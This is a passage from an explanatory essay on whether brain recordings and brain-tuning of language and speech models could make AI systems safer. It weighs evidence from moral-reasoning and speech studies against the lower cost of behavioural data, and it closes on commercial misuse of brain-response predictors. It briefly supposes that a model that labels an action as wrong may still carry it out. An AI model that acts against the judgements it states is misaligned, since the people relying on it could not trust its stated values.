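| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

None of the training methods significantly improved the models' match with the brain. Training on the scans did not improve their answers to moral questions either. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% on the standard test after training on both the scans and ETHICS, and 79.0% after training on ETHICS alone, but repeated runs of the same method ranged from about 50% to over 90%, so the difference is too small to show an improvement. The models also predicted activity no better in the regions of interest than in visual regions, which served as a control.

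This is weak evidence against the idea, because the dataset was small for the task and the models were small even for 2024. Karpov and colleagues conclude that researchers need more recordings of moral reasoning, and Mineault and colleagues also suspect that a lack of data explains the result. The team called its attempt inconclusive in an online post about the project, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*.

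A closer match with brain responses would not have shown that the model was safer either. A model could improve its match by predicting how people read a sentence about theft, without capturing anything about why they condemn it. Higher accuracy on the ETHICS benchmark would have been more relevant, but ETHICS tests whether a model can identify the answer people give, and a model that correctly labels an action as wrong can still take it.

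### Better speech models

Brain-tuning has worked for speech models. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used brain recordings from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. For each person, they trained separate copies of three speech networks (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper) to predict that person's responses in auditory and language areas. They kept only voxels with a fairly high noise ceiling, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person.

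Brain-tuning improved predictions of held-out responses in the higher language areas by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. In all three networks, these predictions depended less on simple features of the sound after tuning. The tuned networks also did better on several practical tasks, such as transcribing speech and identifying words. The real recordings contributed to the benefit, since it disappeared when the researchers trained the networks on scans shuffled in blocks so that the responses no longer matched the stories.

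But the gain they contributed was in capability. The tasks have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's values, such as which word a speaker said. A system that understands speech better will also understand a harmful request better, and nothing in this training affects whether it refuses. The task closest to human feelings was recognising emotion in a voice, where brain-tuning made one network slightly better and the other two slightly worse. Even a large improvement would only have shown that a network could detect distress, an ability that both scammers and counsellors could use.

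Text may provide some of the same benefit more cheaply. For comparison, Moussa and colleagues trained speech networks to match the embeddings of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2. This improved performance on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most.

Newer studies are also mostly about language. Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025) fine-tuned English and Chinese versions of BERT on scans of bilingual people, and the models improved at tasks in both languages, including the one not used for tuning. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), which studies the effects of poor alignment between language models and the brain, uses scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. Such recordings are good for studying language, but the readers had no moral decisions to make.

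Researchers can also change a model first and use the scans only to check the result. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) used prompts or fine-tuning to turn language models into six kinds of expert, then compared these with six brain regions in existing fMRI data. To check whether the match could be chance, it was tested against all 720 ways of pairing the experts with the regions. If a prompt alone can make a model match the brain more closely, a closer match doesn't require training on scans and doesn't by itself make the model safer.

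### Modelling how people think

Mineault and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is a "foundation model of cognition" with three parts. The first would predict what people do in many tasks. The second would express the reasoning behind that behaviour as a readable computer program, and the third would work out how a person with limited time and attention would run that program. An AI system could consult such a model before acting. For example, if Anna told a household robot to get rid of the mess on her desk, the model might predict that she meant the coffee cups and not her passport.

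A model of the human brain would help specify how an AI system should behave, and this use needs behavioural data more than brain scans. The main weakness is that predicting what people do doesn't show what they would endorse. A model that accurately predicts human behaviour will also predict lying, favouritism and cruelty, so somebody still has to decide which behaviours an AI system should copy. Mineault and colleagues recognise this and recommend copying selected strengths, such as cooperation and the ability to understand other minds.

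They also discuss inferring the brain's goals, so that developers could give AI systems the desirable ones and leave out drives such as aggression. One example is the way human wants fade once they are satisfied. An AI system that valued each additional paper clip less than the last would have less reason to turn the whole world into paper clips. The idea is sensible, but developers can build in a diminishing reward without brain scans.

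Brain recordings would be more useful if they revealed goals that nobody had thought of, but current methods are poor at this. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to predict the next word and models trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain responses to podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so they were presumably not translating. Mineault and colleagues also plotted vision scores from Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they match brain recordings, and found that they had hardly changed in six years. Non-identifiability is also a problem for goals, because different goals can fit the same data equally well.

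### Would text and choices do as well?

Supporters of brain data reasonably argue that behaviour doesn't reveal everything about how people think. People often can't explain how they sensed that a conversation was going wrong, or why they braked before they had consciously noticed a child near the road. They may also hide what they think. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain data could be especially valuable for studying states such as intent, deceit and sycophancy, where a person's thoughts may not match their behaviour. Researchers in the moral-judgement experiment also expected scans to add information about how people reach their answers.

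The main objection is that text and choices are much cheaper to collect than brain data and often carry more information. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits a second and that many other kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10. The best fMRI result in their survey, from a study that decoded text, was 6.95 bits a second. Some electrode recordings reached 13, but they require surgery. Mineault and colleagues conclude that collecting brain data on a large scale for this purpose would make sense only if it provided information that behaviour can't, or provided information at a lower cost per bit.

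Even these figures may overstate how much useful information the scanner provides. A decoder that identifies which story Anna is hearing may recover many bits a second, but the researchers already have the story. As with predicting her choices, the useful bits are those that the researchers can't get from the stimulus and her answers, and nobody has measured how many there are.

Researchers could test whether brain scans help by giving two copies of a model the same moral questions and answers, then spending the same amount on extra data for each. One copy would get brain scans, and the other would get more answers and people's explanations of them. Researchers would then test both copies on new situations in which people who had agreed before now disagree, as Anna and Ben would if nobody were watching. If the copy with the scans predicted those disagreements better, supporters would have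 evidence they currently lack.

Brain recording is also improving more slowly than AI computing. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging methods, which are mostly used in animals. The computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months, so it would grow by a factor of 75 to 1,350 in the time electrode recordings take to double once. In their summary of the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues say the criticism that neuroscience has moved too slowly to influence AI is justified. They think that with enough money, the doubling time for electrodes could fall to two years.

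Brain data don't have to match the volume of other training data to be useful, so the comparison is a little unfair. Moussa and colleagues' recordings came to less than 0.7% of the audio used to train the original networks. But developers have to choose safety methods for the systems they are building now, and results from small models may not hold for much larger ones.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press in January 2026, a researcher who studies brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer) describes initially hoping that putting human thought and behaviour into AI would bring it closer to human values. The researcher is now "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development", but still argues that a human brain could plausibly run on a computer within a few decades and that emulations would be valuable for medicine and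 basic science. A safety method that takes a few decades to develop could come too late for the AI systems it was meant to make safe.

### Using predicted responses to hold attention

An accurate response predictor could also do harm. A media company could generate a thousand versions of a video, keep the one with the strongest predicted response in brain regions linked to attention or reward, and repeat the process with new variations. Tuckute and colleagues' "drive" sentences show that such a search can work, but the sentences are odd, which suggests that a strong brain response is not the same as wanting to read on. Platforms can already measure engagement directly by recording what each user watches, skips and shares. TRIBE v2 predicts only an average person's response by default, and it is less accurate in the deep brain structures associated with reward.

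A predictor would be most useful to such a company before a video is released, when there are no viewing figures yet. It would become more dangerous if the company combined it with data about individual users and checked which predicted responses kept people watching. Privacy rules might not prevent this. A law that protected only brain recordings would not cover responses predicted from the video alone, because the company would never have scanned the people it was trying to influence.
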